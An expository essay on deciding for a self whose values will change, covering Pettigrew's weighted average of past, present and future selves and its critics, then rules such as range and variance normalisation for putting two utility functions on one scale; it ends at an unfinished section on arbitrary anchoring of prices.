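The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), objected to judging how well off people are by preferences that have adapted to their circumstances. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but we wouldn't conclude that it is as well off as a fox that eats them.

This objection challenges the second half of the before-and-after test. If the police training will make Aneri favour police work, her approval afterwards may show only that the training worked. The tendency to favour what one already has keeps von Weizsäcker's sequences from cycling, but it also makes her later approval suspect.

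Unlike the fox, which adapts to having no choice without noticing, Aneri would be choosing between two available jobs and can foresee how her values will change. Elster distinguished the fox's kind of adaptation from deliberately shaping one's own character. Aneri's present values also have causes, such as her upbringing and the people around her. If she disregarded every value her circumstances had produced, she would have nothing left to judge by. To disregard only some of them, she needs a way to tell good influences from bad ones, and her two sets of values may disagree about that too.

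Pettigrew gives an example in which later approval isn't enough to justify a choice. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Whichever she does, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one. At present she strongly prefers to wait, and Pettigrew thinks this should decide the matter. She would be glad of either choice afterwards, so that gladness can't justify having a child now.

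### Looking for values that don't change

Aneri's problem would disappear if her values only seemed to change. Pettigrew enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and a friend asks him on Monday which to deliver on Friday. He should ask for chocolate, because he wants the pleasure of eating on both days and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because then he would end up eating it, which is funny because by then he would enjoy it.

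To treat Aneri the same way, we would have to find something she values throughout. Pettigrew's best suggestion is getting what she endorses at the time. But police work will suit her later values slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones, so she would have to join the police, however much her values were going to change. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if we were happy to abandon it whenever different values would be easier to satisfy.

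He also objects that this approach puts too much weight on satisfying preferences in the moment. He imagines a writer who badly wants to have finished a novel, takes no pleasure in a half-finished one, and knows she will stop caring once it is done. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, yet it seems perfectly reasonable for her to write the novel.

Aneri might instead consult her preferences about what to prefer. In "Preference among Preferences" (1974), Richard Jeffrey described a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. We could represent such higher-order preferences with a utility function over utility functions. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in joking with friends, but wishes he were slightly more frivolous, like his friend Gail. If we let Giang's higher-order preference decide,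 he should spend more time with Gail and let her influence him. According to Pettigrew, Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to this.

Appealing to higher-order preferences helps Giang, but it may not help Aneri. She might be content to value self-direction now and, after police training, be just as content to value conformity. Her higher-order preferences before and after training would then conflict, just as her ordinary ones do. She could appeal to preferences about her higher-order preferences, but these might change too.

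Pettigrew also denies that higher-order preferences have any special authority. When Jeffrey's smoker notices the conflict, he could give up his preference for smoking or stop wishing that he didn't want to smoke. Either change would make his preferences consistent, just as any of the three repairs would fix the pizza circle. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them. A smoker who has thought hard about his addiction may well trust the preference he formed through that thinking over his craving. But this is a reason to trust careful reflection, and Aneri could reflect as carefully after becoming a police officer as she can now.

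On a more ambitious view, which Pettigrew attributes in roughly this form to Ralph Wedgwood, there is one true utility function, and people's values are their best estimates of it. This would give Aneri an external standard. A change in her values would be a change of opinion about that function, and she could ask whether her later opinion will be better informed.

If police training would teach Aneri that conformity is worth more than she thought, she should take this into account now. But not every change of opinion is a discovery. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be convinced he is floating in outer space, and he has no reason to start believing it now. On the one-true-utility view, Aneri has to decide whether police training is more likely to teach her something about what is valuable or just change her opinion, as the mushrooms would.

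Pettigrew accepts some objective facts about value, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But for such facts to settle Aneri's choice, they must include whether self-direction is better than conformity, and by how much. He finds it implausible that they do. If they don't, her present and later values aren't competing estimates of anything, so she can't resolve the conflict between them by learning more.

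### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats Aneri as a group of past, present and future selves. Her present self makes the decision, but on behalf of the whole group, like a chief executive who will later hand over to a successor. To find the value of an outcome, she takes a weighted average of the utilities that her various selves assign to it:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

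Here U₁ to Uₙ are the selves' utilities, and α₁ to αₙ are weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, she maximises the expected value of this weighted average.

She doesn't average her beliefs, because all her selves are trying to find out the truth, and her present beliefs can already take account of what she expects to believe later. Her selves' values have no such common aim. When someone decides for a group, the others can't complain of unfairness if she hears what they believe and then uses her own beliefs, but they can if she also uses only her own values.

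To apply the formula, we have to put the utilities of Aneri's selves on a common scale. That is a separate problem, and we assume here that it has been solved. Suppose conservation work is worth 8 by her present values, while police work is worth 3 by her present values and 9 by her police values. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change, so it is worth 8 both now and later. For simplicity, we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α and her later self a weight of 1 − α. Police work is then worth 3α + 9(1 − α), or 9 − 6α.

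| Weight of her present self | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 1/10 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 1/6 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 7 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 8 |

She should join the police only if her present self has a weight below 1/6. Police work is worth 5 less to her present self and only 1 more to her later self, so her later self must count more than five times as much. The threshold depends heavily on the numbers. In one of Pettigrew's own versions, conservation is worth 5, and police work is worth 3 now and 10 later. She should then join the police if her present self has a weight below 5/7.

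Paul worries that Aneri may not know what police work will be like for her. Pettigrew replies that she can list the utilities she might come to have and use statistics or other people's testimony to judge how likely each is. Suppose her values adapt with probability p, and that if they don't, police work will still be worth 3 to her later. The average is then 3 + 6p(1 − α), which is more than 8 only if p(1 − α) is above 5/6. So if p is 5/6 or less, she should choose conservation whatever weights she uses.

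A weighted average can disagree with the before-and-after test even when the test gives a clear answer. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus, each including a dessert and a pill that changes one's tastes. The first menu's pill would make him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and its dessert is lemon sorbet. The second menu's pill would make him hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and its dessert is chocolate ice cream. He would prefer chocolate after taking either pill, so the second menu looks better if we compare only how he ranks the desserts. But he would enjoy the dessert on the first menu and hate the one on the second. The first menu is clearly the better choice, and we can only explain why by comparing how much he would like the sorbet after the first pill with how much he would like the ice cream after the second.

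### How much each self should count

Pettigrew takes his main idea about the weights from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that our concern for our past and future selves should depend on how closely we are connected to them. Shared memories, beliefs and experiences connect two selves, and these connections usually weaken over time. Shared values also connect them. Police training would leave Aneri with rather different values, so her present self has a reason to give her police self less weight.

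Parfit illustrates the importance of shared values with the example of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. The nobleman is a socialist, so he signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can cancel. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. Years later he loses them and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the other from it, but the older man's values have changed so much that he may no longer count as that person.

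A person's past values can also matter to a decision. For years, Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted to be a musician, and she gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study particle physics. Then two offers arrive on the same day: some friends invite her to join a band, and a university offers her a place. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies that Blandine owes her university place partly to the sacrifices of her past selves, so it is reasonable for her to give their values some weight, as someone might give weight to the values of a dead grandmother who had made sacrifices for their education.

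Giving every self the same weight might seem fairer, but it can justify learning to value oppression. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society can either campaign for modest reforms or teach herself to value the society as it is. If she campaigns, her past, present and later selves each assign 4 to the result. If she adapts, her past and present selves assign 2, but her later self assigns 9. With equal weights, campaigning is worth 4 and adapting is worth 13/3, or about 4.3, so she should adapt. Pettigrew calls such a conclusion monstrous. He could exclude selves with impermissible values, but he thinks the problem also arises in milder cases, where we would say that someone had sold out. Giving less weight to selves with distant values makes it harder to justify such a change.

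### Preferences that won't stay put

The value of an option can depend on how finely Aneri describes it. Suppose police work means either patrol or desk work, and she now considers each equally likely. Her police self would assign 12 to patrol work and 0 to desk work, and would be 75% confident of getting patrol work because she would be more optimistic, not because she had learned anything new. If Aneri treats police work as a single option, her police self values it at 0.75 × 12 = 9. If she considers patrol and desk work separately, using her police self's utilities but her own present probabilities, its value is 0.5 × 12 = 6. This could change her decision, since conservation is worth 8, which is less than 9 but more than 6.

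Pettigrew gives a longer example, about whether to adopt a child. Adopting is worth 2 and not adopting 1, but the value of adopting falls to 0 when he distinguishes an introverted child from an extroverted one. His probabilities allow the parent to become certain of something false, such as that an introverted child is an extrovert. In this example, if the parent's beliefs changed only in response to evidence, as Pettigrew's general argument assumes, adopting would be worth 2 under both descriptions. The problem remains for people like our optimistic police officer, whose beliefs change for other reasons.

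His solution is to describe the options in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, so that adding more detail would not change the options' utilities. Aneri should therefore distinguish patrol work from desk work and use 6. This gives a definite answer, but she has to know what all her possible selves would care about before she can tell whether her description is detailed enough.

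Aneri's preferences can also change because her present self changes. Suppose she has joined the police and can choose between two postings. At the start of her training, she assigns 8 to a posting with some independence and 3 to a strict one. Once her values have adapted, she will assign 4 to the independent posting and 9 to the strict one. If she always gives her present self a weight of 2/3 and her other self 1/3, the independent posting is worth about 6.7 at first and the strict one 5. Later, the independent posting is worth about 5.3 and the strict one 7.

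She might therefore pay for the independent posting at first and later pay again to transfer to the strict one, which she could have had for free. With equal weights, each posting would be worth 6 at both times and she would have no reason to pay. But besides encouraging people to adapt to oppression, equal weights would make her decisions feel alien to her, because selves decades away, with whom she may share few memories or values, would have as much influence as her present self.

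### Why Pettigrew tolerates being exploitable

Pettigrew rejects Gustafsson's view that a single possible situation, however unlikely, can show that preferences are irrational. Aneri may never face this pair of offers, and preferences that would serve her badly in one unlikely situation may still serve her better than the alternatives in other situations.

He illustrates this with two theatre tickets. In the morning he prefers *Hamilton* to *In the Heights*, and in the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights*. He might pay for *Hamilton* in the morning and pay again to switch in the afternoon, although he could have had *In the Heights* for free. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved the money. But if he could choose only in the morning, that steady preference would have led him to pick *In the Heights*, which is the wrong ticket by his actual morning preferences.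 No steady preference does at least as well as his changing ones in every situation, judged by both his morning and his afternoon preferences.

Beliefs are different, according to Pettigrew. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. She will accept a pair of bets that guarantees a loss. Other degrees of belief would also earn her more on average over all the bets she might face, however tall Andi is. This argument works because she values money in the same way throughout, which gives us a fixed measure of how well each set of beliefs does. We have no such measure for Aneri, because what counts as doing well changes for her.

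This is a good reason not to treat Aneri like the agent that preferred pizza toppings in a circle. That agent's preferences conflicted at a single time, whereas Aneri has a consistent ranking whenever she chooses. She can also avoid wasting money without fixing her values forever. If she foresees that she will pay to transfer to the strict posting, she has no reason to pay for the independent one now. But she can't use the threat of exploitation to decide between her present and later values, since keeping either would protect her from it.

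### Who sets the weights

A person using Pettigrew's theory still needs to know which weights to use. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that the theory's only strict requirement is that the weights sum to one. If Aneri already leans towards one job, she can usually find weights that support it. Pettigrew offers reasons for preferring some weights to others, but in Open for Debate he accepts that our duties to our other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room".

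Burri tests his reasons on the case of Fernando, who can join a pension scheme that will give 10% of his payments to charity after he retires. He can't reverse the decision later. He wants to join now, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should join, because he is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self, whose values are quite different.

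Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same argument, she should commit her savings to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable to give Fernanda's retired self more weight because that self's values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since he doesn't claim to list every consideration that bears on the weights. But then the weights depend on a moral judgement that averaging doesn't supply. If Fernanda's present and retired selves disagree about which values are better, the conflict between their utilities recurs in the choice of weights, and she needs an external standard to settle it.

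Leaving the decision to the present self brings back path dependence. Suppose Aneri always gives her present self half the weight. Police work is currently worth 6 to her and conservation 8, so she chooses conservation. If she were already a police officer, staying would be worth 9. Moving to conservation might be worth 1 by her police values and 8 once she had adapted to it, which averages 4.5, so she would stay in the police. The same rule keeps her in whichever job she already has. She could avoid this by fixing her weights in advance, but she would have to choose them using the values she had at the time.

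Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book to people looking for practical guidance, but only because she believes that no work in decision theory can do much better. The book does help Aneri see what she has to decide. With the numbers above, caring equally about her present and later selves wouldn't justify joining the police. She would have to care more than five times as much about the person she would become as about the person she is now.

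### When the risk is part of the value

Even with agreed weights, Aneri might be unable to assign the right numbers to the jobs. Pettigrew measures utilities by asking which gambles a person would accept, as we did for the traveller's three cities. This method assumes that a chance matters only because of the good it might bring.

Randell argues that this assumption fails for some transformative experiences, because the risk is part of what makes them valuable. Her clearest example is mountaineering. Without the danger, climbers might still enjoy the view, but they wouldn't have the same sense of adventure or achievement. Similarly, winning a lottery can be worth something even when the prize is worthless, because the win was unlikely.

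Randell extends the argument to risks to one's character. A new teacher whose colleagues have given up on their students may come to share that attitude and stop caring, which would be bad for her and for the students. But if she faces the risk and still manages to help her students, she can take a pride in her work that she couldn't have had without the risk. Aneri might likewise value becoming a police officer partly because she doesn't know who she will be afterwards.

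If so, a gamble may not measure what police work is worth to her. To use Pettigrew's method, she has to compare police work, as a sure thing, with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. But police work with a guaranteed effect on her character would be a different experience from the one she is considering, and she might like or dislike the gamble's risk for its own sake.

If she includes the risk in the description of the outcome, as "police work, having risked becoming someone I would now dislike", the outcome can only come about if she faces that risk. If the risk was 30%, she can't sensibly ask how good it would be to get the same outcome for certain, or with a 10% chance of failure, because the size of the risk is part of the outcome she is trying to value.

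Someone who dreads a risk to their character, rather than being attracted to it, should count it against police work. If Aneri gives her present and later selves equal weight, police work is worth 6 and conservation 8, so the risk would have to add more than 2 to the value of police work to make her join the police. If Randell is right, she can't find out whether it does by asking herself which gambles she would accept.

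## Two candidate utility functions put on one scale

Pettigrew can average the utilities of Aneri's present and later selves only if they share a scale. An agent whose values never change can face the same problem. Suppose it must choose one of four options and isn't sure which of two utility functions, u and v, it should act on. It gives them equal credence (it considers each equally likely to be right) and wants to take both into account.

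The obvious method is to add the two utilities of each option and choose the highest total.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u + v | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2u + v | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding 5 to every number in v would raise every total by 5 and leave the choice unchanged, so the two functions don't need a common zero. They do need a common unit, because doubling u would change the agent's choice from B to A, even though u would still represent the same preferences.

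Let k be the number of units of v that one unit of u is worth. A's total is then k and B's is 0.1k + 1, so A wins if k is above 10/9 (about 1.11) and B wins if k is below that. C and D can't win on any scale, because B is as good as C by v and better by u, and A is as good as D by v and better by u. The agent can therefore narrow its choice to A and B without a scale, but it needs one to choose between them.

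### Why there may be no common scale

Neither function determines k, for the same reason that we couldn't tell from two travellers' choices which of them cared more about going to Cardiff.

Economists call this the problem of comparing utilities between persons. According to Narens and Luce (1983), arguments that such comparisons are impossible usually follow the economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the feeling in one mind with the feeling in another. If the only obstacle were that we can't look into other minds, an agent comparing two functions of its own might escape it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard treats the problem as a special case of knowing other minds. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper argues instead that comparisons would remain impossible even if we had full access to everyone's mental states, because the utilities belong to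 different subjects.

*What Will Be Best for Me?* (Baumann, 2018) extends the doubt to a single person. Simone is deciding whether to have a child, and she expects to end up strongly preferring whichever life she chooses. Each of her two possible future selves could assign 0 to the option she likes least and 1 to the option she likes most. But Baumann argues that these numbers depend on the range of options each self considers, and the two selves may consider different ranges. He concludes that in big decisions there is often no better option, so Simone may have no reason to choose one over the other.

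Philosophers who are uncertain about morality have the same difficulty comparing moral theories. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population, which average utilitarianism forbids and total utilitarianism requires. Is doing this more wrong according to the average view than refusing is according to the total view? John Broome thinks most such questions have no answer, because each theory measures the value of a change in population in its own units.

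These arguments show that preferences alone don't determine k. It is harder to show that nothing else could, and several people have proposed other ways to determine it.

### Equal ranges or equal variances

One proposal, the *range rule* or zero-one rule, uses only the numbers inside each function. It rescales each function so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Both u and v already have this form, so k is 1 and the agent chooses B.

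The *variance rule* rescales both functions to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the utilities from their mean. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 0.42 for u and 0.5 for v. Dividing each function by its standard deviation gives A a total of 1/0.42, or about 2.38, and B a total of 0.1/0.42 + 1/0.5, or about 2.24, so the agent now chooses A.

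The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli each mentioned another rule of this kind to show that the range rule is arbitrary. Sen's amounts to equalising the distance from the worst option to the mean, and Sepielli's equalises the distance from the mean to the best option.

| What the rule makes equal | In u | In v | k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
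| Best minus mean | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0.69 | B |
| Mean minus worst | 0.275 | 0.5 | 1.82 | A |
| Average gap between two options | 0.52 | 0.67 | 1.29 | A |
| Standard deviation (variance) | 0.42 | 0.5 | 1.19 | A |

### When the menu changes

The variance rule's result depends on options that the agent would never choose. Without D, the standard deviations are about 0.45 and 0.47, so k falls to 1.05 and the agent chooses B. Adding D makes the agent switch to A, even though neither function ranks D above any other option. The agent also switches from A to B if the menu lists A twice, because k then falls to 1.03.

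Duplicates don't affect the range rule, but a new extreme does. Suppose we add an option E that is worth 0 by u and −0.2 by v. The range of v grows to 1.2, so k rises to 1.2 and the agent switches from B to A. Pettigrew objects to the rule for a similar reason. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of worse outcomes. Each new worst outcome gets 0, which raises the value of everything above it, so lemon ice cream becomes more valuable to Michael each time.

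An agent that rescales its functions for every menu can even acquire circular preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every rule in the earlier table treats the theories alike, so the agent chooses the option with more credence behind it. It chooses B over A (70% of its credence favors B), C over B (70%), and A over C (60%). The three theories produce a circle, just as taste, price and health did for the pizza toppings.

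Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend setting the scale once. The agent averages the variance over all the menus it might face, weighting each menu by the probability the agent gave it before learning anything (its prior). Using a single scale also allows one decision to have higher stakes than another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a rule that rescales every menu separately can't reflect this difference.

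The agent can also use its prior to deal with duplicates, by dividing A's probability between the two copies. But then it needs probabilities for the options. Probabilities of 2/5 for A and 1/5 for each of the others have the same effect as listing A twice, so they lead the agent to choose B, whereas equal probabilities lead it to choose A. Two agents with the same u and v but different priors could therefore choose differently.

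### The argument for equal variances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of *equal say*, according to which theories with equal credence should have equal influence on what the agent does. They argue that the range rule violates it. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The range rule treats lying under the absolutist theory as equally bad as condemning ten billion people to agony under the utilitarian one. Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

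The range rule gives this result because it ignores how options are spread between the extremes. A theory that puts almost all options at the top or bottom gets far more influence than one that puts most of them near the middle. In our example, v has two options at the top and two at the bottom, while u has one option far above the rest. The variance rule reduces v's influence relative to u's, so the agent switches to A.

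Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. In the first, they plot each function as a point with one coordinate per option. A function that assigns every option the same number has no influence on the choice, and all such functions lie on a single line. They propose measuring a function's influence by its distance from that line. With four options, this distance is twice the standard deviation, so equal distances require equal variances. The distance is 0.84 for u and 1 for v.

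This result depends on using ordinary distance. If the distance between two functions is instead the largest difference between them on any one option, the same argument supports the range rule. If it is the sum of the differences, the argument supports a rule based on how far utilities lie from their median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find ordinary distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this doesn't settle the matter.

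Their other argument for equalising variance uses the idea of voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election. Suppose we don't know how the agent divides its credence among many utility functions, and we add a tiny amount of credence in one of them, u. The chance that this tips the choice from option B to option A is proportional to the gap between A and B under u. If we equalise only this chance across functions, we equalise the average gap between options. But a tipped choice is also worth more when the gap is larger, so the chance multiplied by the gain is proportional to the square of the gap. Equalising the average squared gap is the same as equalising the variance.

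Only the variance rule has support from both arguments, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best rule of its kind. Their paper is the basis for much of the fourth chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book on how to act when unsure which moral theory is true.

Both arguments assume that equally credible functions should have equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to v, perhaps the agent should accept that. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it is more clearly useful to an agent that must decide even though no real comparison exists, or that wants to prevent an unlikely theory with enormous stakes from determining every decision. Equal say is a reasonable policy for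 such an agent, but the agent can't discover it by studying u and v.

### An argument from symmetry

In *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong tries to derive a scale without appealing to fairness. He starts with two functions that turn into each other when the options are swapped in pairs. If the agent gives them equal credence, nothing distinguishes them, so it should give them equal weight. But this reasoning fails if the credences differ even slightly, such as 49% and 51%.

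Armstrong's argument also covers unequal credences. Suppose f assigns 3, 2 and 0 to options X, Y and Z, while g assigns them 0, 3 and 2. Both functions use the same three numbers in a different order. The agent can therefore think of itself as having one utility function over three prizes, worth 3, 2 and 0, but not knowing which option leads to which prize. This is ordinary uncertainty about facts, so the agent can maximise expected utility. If its credence in f is p, X is worth 3p, Y is worth 3 − p and Z is worth 2 − 2p. It should choose X if p is above 3/4 and otherwise Y.

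In a comment, Cotton-Barratt suspected that Armstrong's argument depended on how one matches options to prizes, and that a different matching would generally lead to different recommendations. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same recommendation. Armstrong seems to be right, because X is still worth 3 if f is correct and 0 if g is, no matter how we label the prizes.

But Cotton-Barratt reasonably suspected a hidden assumption in the argument, namely that a prize worth 3 by f is as valuable as a prize worth 3 by g. Suppose f ranks the options by how many lives they save and g ranks them by how tidy they leave the office. The numbers could follow the same pattern, but few people would treat the stakes as equal. Armstrong's agent treats them as equal because it considers only the pattern.

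The argument also can't settle our original example, because u has three different values and v has only two, so no rescaling makes their numbers match. When a rescaling does make the numbers match and the options count equally, all the rules in the table agree, so the argument gives the agent no reason to prefer any one of them.

### Armstrong's axioms

To distinguish between the rules, Armstrong tested them against further requirements in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*. *Utility reflection* requires a function and its exact opposite to get the same scale. *Cloning indifference* requires that duplicate options make no difference. Two irrelevance axioms, one weak and one strong, require that the scale not depend on information irrelevant to all the candidate functions.

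Only the range rule satisfies all four conditions. The rules that Sen and Sepielli mentioned fail reflection and cloning. The variance rule fails cloning and strong irrelevance, and the average-gap rule satisfies only reflection.

Armstrong is particularly worried that irrelevant observations can change the weights. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he treats complete policies as the options and points out that an agent might notice whether a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. Suppose the agent has an even chance of facing a decision that matters only by u or one that matters only by v, and each decision is between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. Across all policies, expected utility has a standard deviation of 0.25 for both functions. Now suppose that before the v decision, the agent will see a star that is equally likely to look red or blue. It could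 choose differently in the two cases, which adds policies that do moderately well by v. The standard deviation for v falls to about 0.18, so the variance rule gives v 41% more weight. The star doesn't affect the weights under the range rule.

This example doesn't apply to the version of the variance rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer. That version averages the variance over separate decisions instead of calculating it across policies, and splitting one decision into two equally likely copies leaves the average unchanged. The rule still needs a prior to deal with duplicates. Armstrong himself thinks an agent with a probability measure over its options can more reasonably ignore the cloning axiom.

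According to Armstrong, a normalisation can meet the stricter requirement that irrelevant options never change the choice only if it lets a single function dictate everything or sometimes chooses an option that every function ranks lower than another. So a better rule couldn't remove the menu effects described above.

Armstrong developed this work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but writes that in a sense it failed, because no rule was clearly superior in every way. Although one rule passes all his tests, he finds a different one most appealing. That rule equalizes the distance from the mean to the best option, and he likes it because an agent's job is to get from the result of a random policy to that of the best one. He distrusts the range rule's use of the worst outcome because it might encourage extortion.

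### Anchors outside the numbers

Pettigrew regards the strength of a desire as a real psychological quantity, so he rejects the assumption that a utility function represents only a pattern of choices. If Aneri wants something more strongly, she will usually hope for it more, take greater risks to get it and be more disappointed if she doesn't. Her choices among lotteries are evidence of this strength, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. If he is right, k can have a correct value, and the problem is how to measure it.

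The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy to compare different people's utilities. Aneri would ask herself whether she'd rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and a single set of such preferences would put Ben's and Camille's utilities on one scale. She could try the same with her future selves. But if Paul is right about transformative experiences, Aneri can't imagine her police self well enough to do this.

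Pettigrew also considers *fixed points*, an idea he takes from Jacob Ross's work on moral theories. Theories that disagree about rights may still agree about outcomes in which nobody violates any. If two theories agree on the value of each of two such outcomes, and those values differ, the outcomes fix both the zero and the unit of a common scale. Chocolate and vanilla ice cream can't serve as fixed points for Aneri, even though police training won't change how much she likes either. A complete outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and the training changes how much she values every outcome that includes a job. Even "eating chocolate ice cream" as a whole gains value, because as a police officer she would be certain of eating it in a career she had come to like.

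The *interval* between chocolate and vanilla may stay constant when everything else is the same. This fixes the unit, which would be enough to determine k for our agent. Aneri also needs a common zero because her choice determines which later self will exist. If we add 5 to the utilities of her police self, we raise the value of joining the police without changing the value of conservation work.

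Pettigrew solves this with *matching intervals*. Suppose Aneri now assigns 2 to being a police officer who eats vanilla and 3 to being one who eats chocolate. She judges that training would raise the value of the chocolate outcome by the current difference between the two, which is 1, so its later value on her present scale is 4. A second judgement of this kind about a different outcome fixes the rest of the scale. Aneri doesn't have to know the absolute strength of any desire, but she must be able to compare a change in her values with a difference between two outcomes. This is a comparison across utility functions, so a follower of Baumann would deny that she can make it.

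Anchors can lead to extreme results when applied to theories. In our example, u and v share only one strict preference, for B over D. If the agent decides that this preference is equally strong on both, one unit of u is worth ten units of v, and A beats B by 10 to 2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a more extreme case. Suppose someone is almost certain of utilitarianism but has 0.0001% credence in a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If she assumes that both theories value a life equally, she should refuse to lie unless the lie would save roughly 10⁹⁴ people. Equal say would prevent this, but if the theories do value a life equally, it would also misrepresent how they compare.

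A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested the more practical anchor of treating $1 as equally valuable by every function. He then noticed that this can leave a function with no resources. If money has diminishing returns, the less the agent spends on a function, the more an extra dollar is worth by that function. To keep $1 equally valuable by every function, the agent would scale that function down, then spend even less on it, and the cycle would repeat.

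### Acting without a scale

The agent could follow the function in which it has most credence. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have argued for doing this with moral theories. This rule gives no answer when the credences are equal, and otherwise its answer depends on how the agent counts functions. If the agent has 40% credence in u and 60% in v, it follows v. If it then distinguishes two slightly different versions of v and gives each 30%, it follows u, although its opinion has hardly changed.

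The agent could also imagine a negotiation between one person who has u and another who has v, and apply Nash's solution, as the two pizza eaters could. If they get D when they fail to agree, the product of their gains is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. A lottery with a 4/9 chance of A and a 5/9 chance of B does better, with a product of about 0.28. Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units of u and v, so the agent doesn't need a common unit.

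But bargaining does need a default, which is what the two people get if they don't agree. If the default is A, the person with u rejects everything else and the result is A. If the default is C, the person with v accepts only B or C, and the result is B. Two people who are negotiating may have a natural default, such as each keeping what they own. An agent that is unsure about its own utility function has no one to negotiate with, so it has to choose the default itself. Its choice also implies a scale. An agent that adds utilities would be willing to decide between A and B by lottery only if k were exactly 10/9.

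The commenter who proposed the dollar anchor also suggested that the agent could assign half its resources to each function now and postpone further bargaining until it better understands how to combine them. This may be sensible for someone dividing a budget, but it doesn't help an agent that must choose between A and B today.

A rough scale may be enough. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models comparisons between people as an incomplete ranking, which leaves some comparisons without an answer. If our agent is confident that k is between 2 and 5, it should choose A even though it doesn't know k exactly. If it knows only that k is between 0.5 and 2, it has a gap in its preferences between A and B, like the agent with no view on how anchovy compares with mushroom.

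### What consistency leaves open

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's members and the group itself all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. So if our agent wants to be coherent and to respect whatever u and v agree on, it should act as if k had a definite value. The theorem doesn't determine that value. The agent chooses B with k = 1.1 and A with k = 1.2, and it is equally coherent either way as long as it uses the same k for every menu.

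Karni and Weymark derive the range rule by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's. The axiom applies when two people have conflicting preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. To use it, we must already be able to tell when two people's preferences are equally strong, which is the comparison we lacked.

The other arguments from symmetry get their scale in the same way. Measuring distance by the largest difference gives the range rule, and using ordinary Euclidean distance gives the variance rule. Armstrong's permutations give a scale if the agent is willing to ignore what the options are. These requirements can still help an agent reject a rule. For example, if it thinks that a function and its exact opposite should have equal influence, it can discard the two rules that measure from the mean to one extreme. But to choose between equal ranges and equal variances,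 it has to decide what to equalise, and u and v don't determine that.

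## Buyers whose prices follow an arbitrary number

The price someone says she would pay for a bottle of wine may depend on a number that has nothing to do with the wine, so dollars may not provide the common scale that u and v lacked. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which people's valuations were sensible relative to one another, but their general level followed a number that the experimenters had asked them to consider first.

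### Bids and social security numbers

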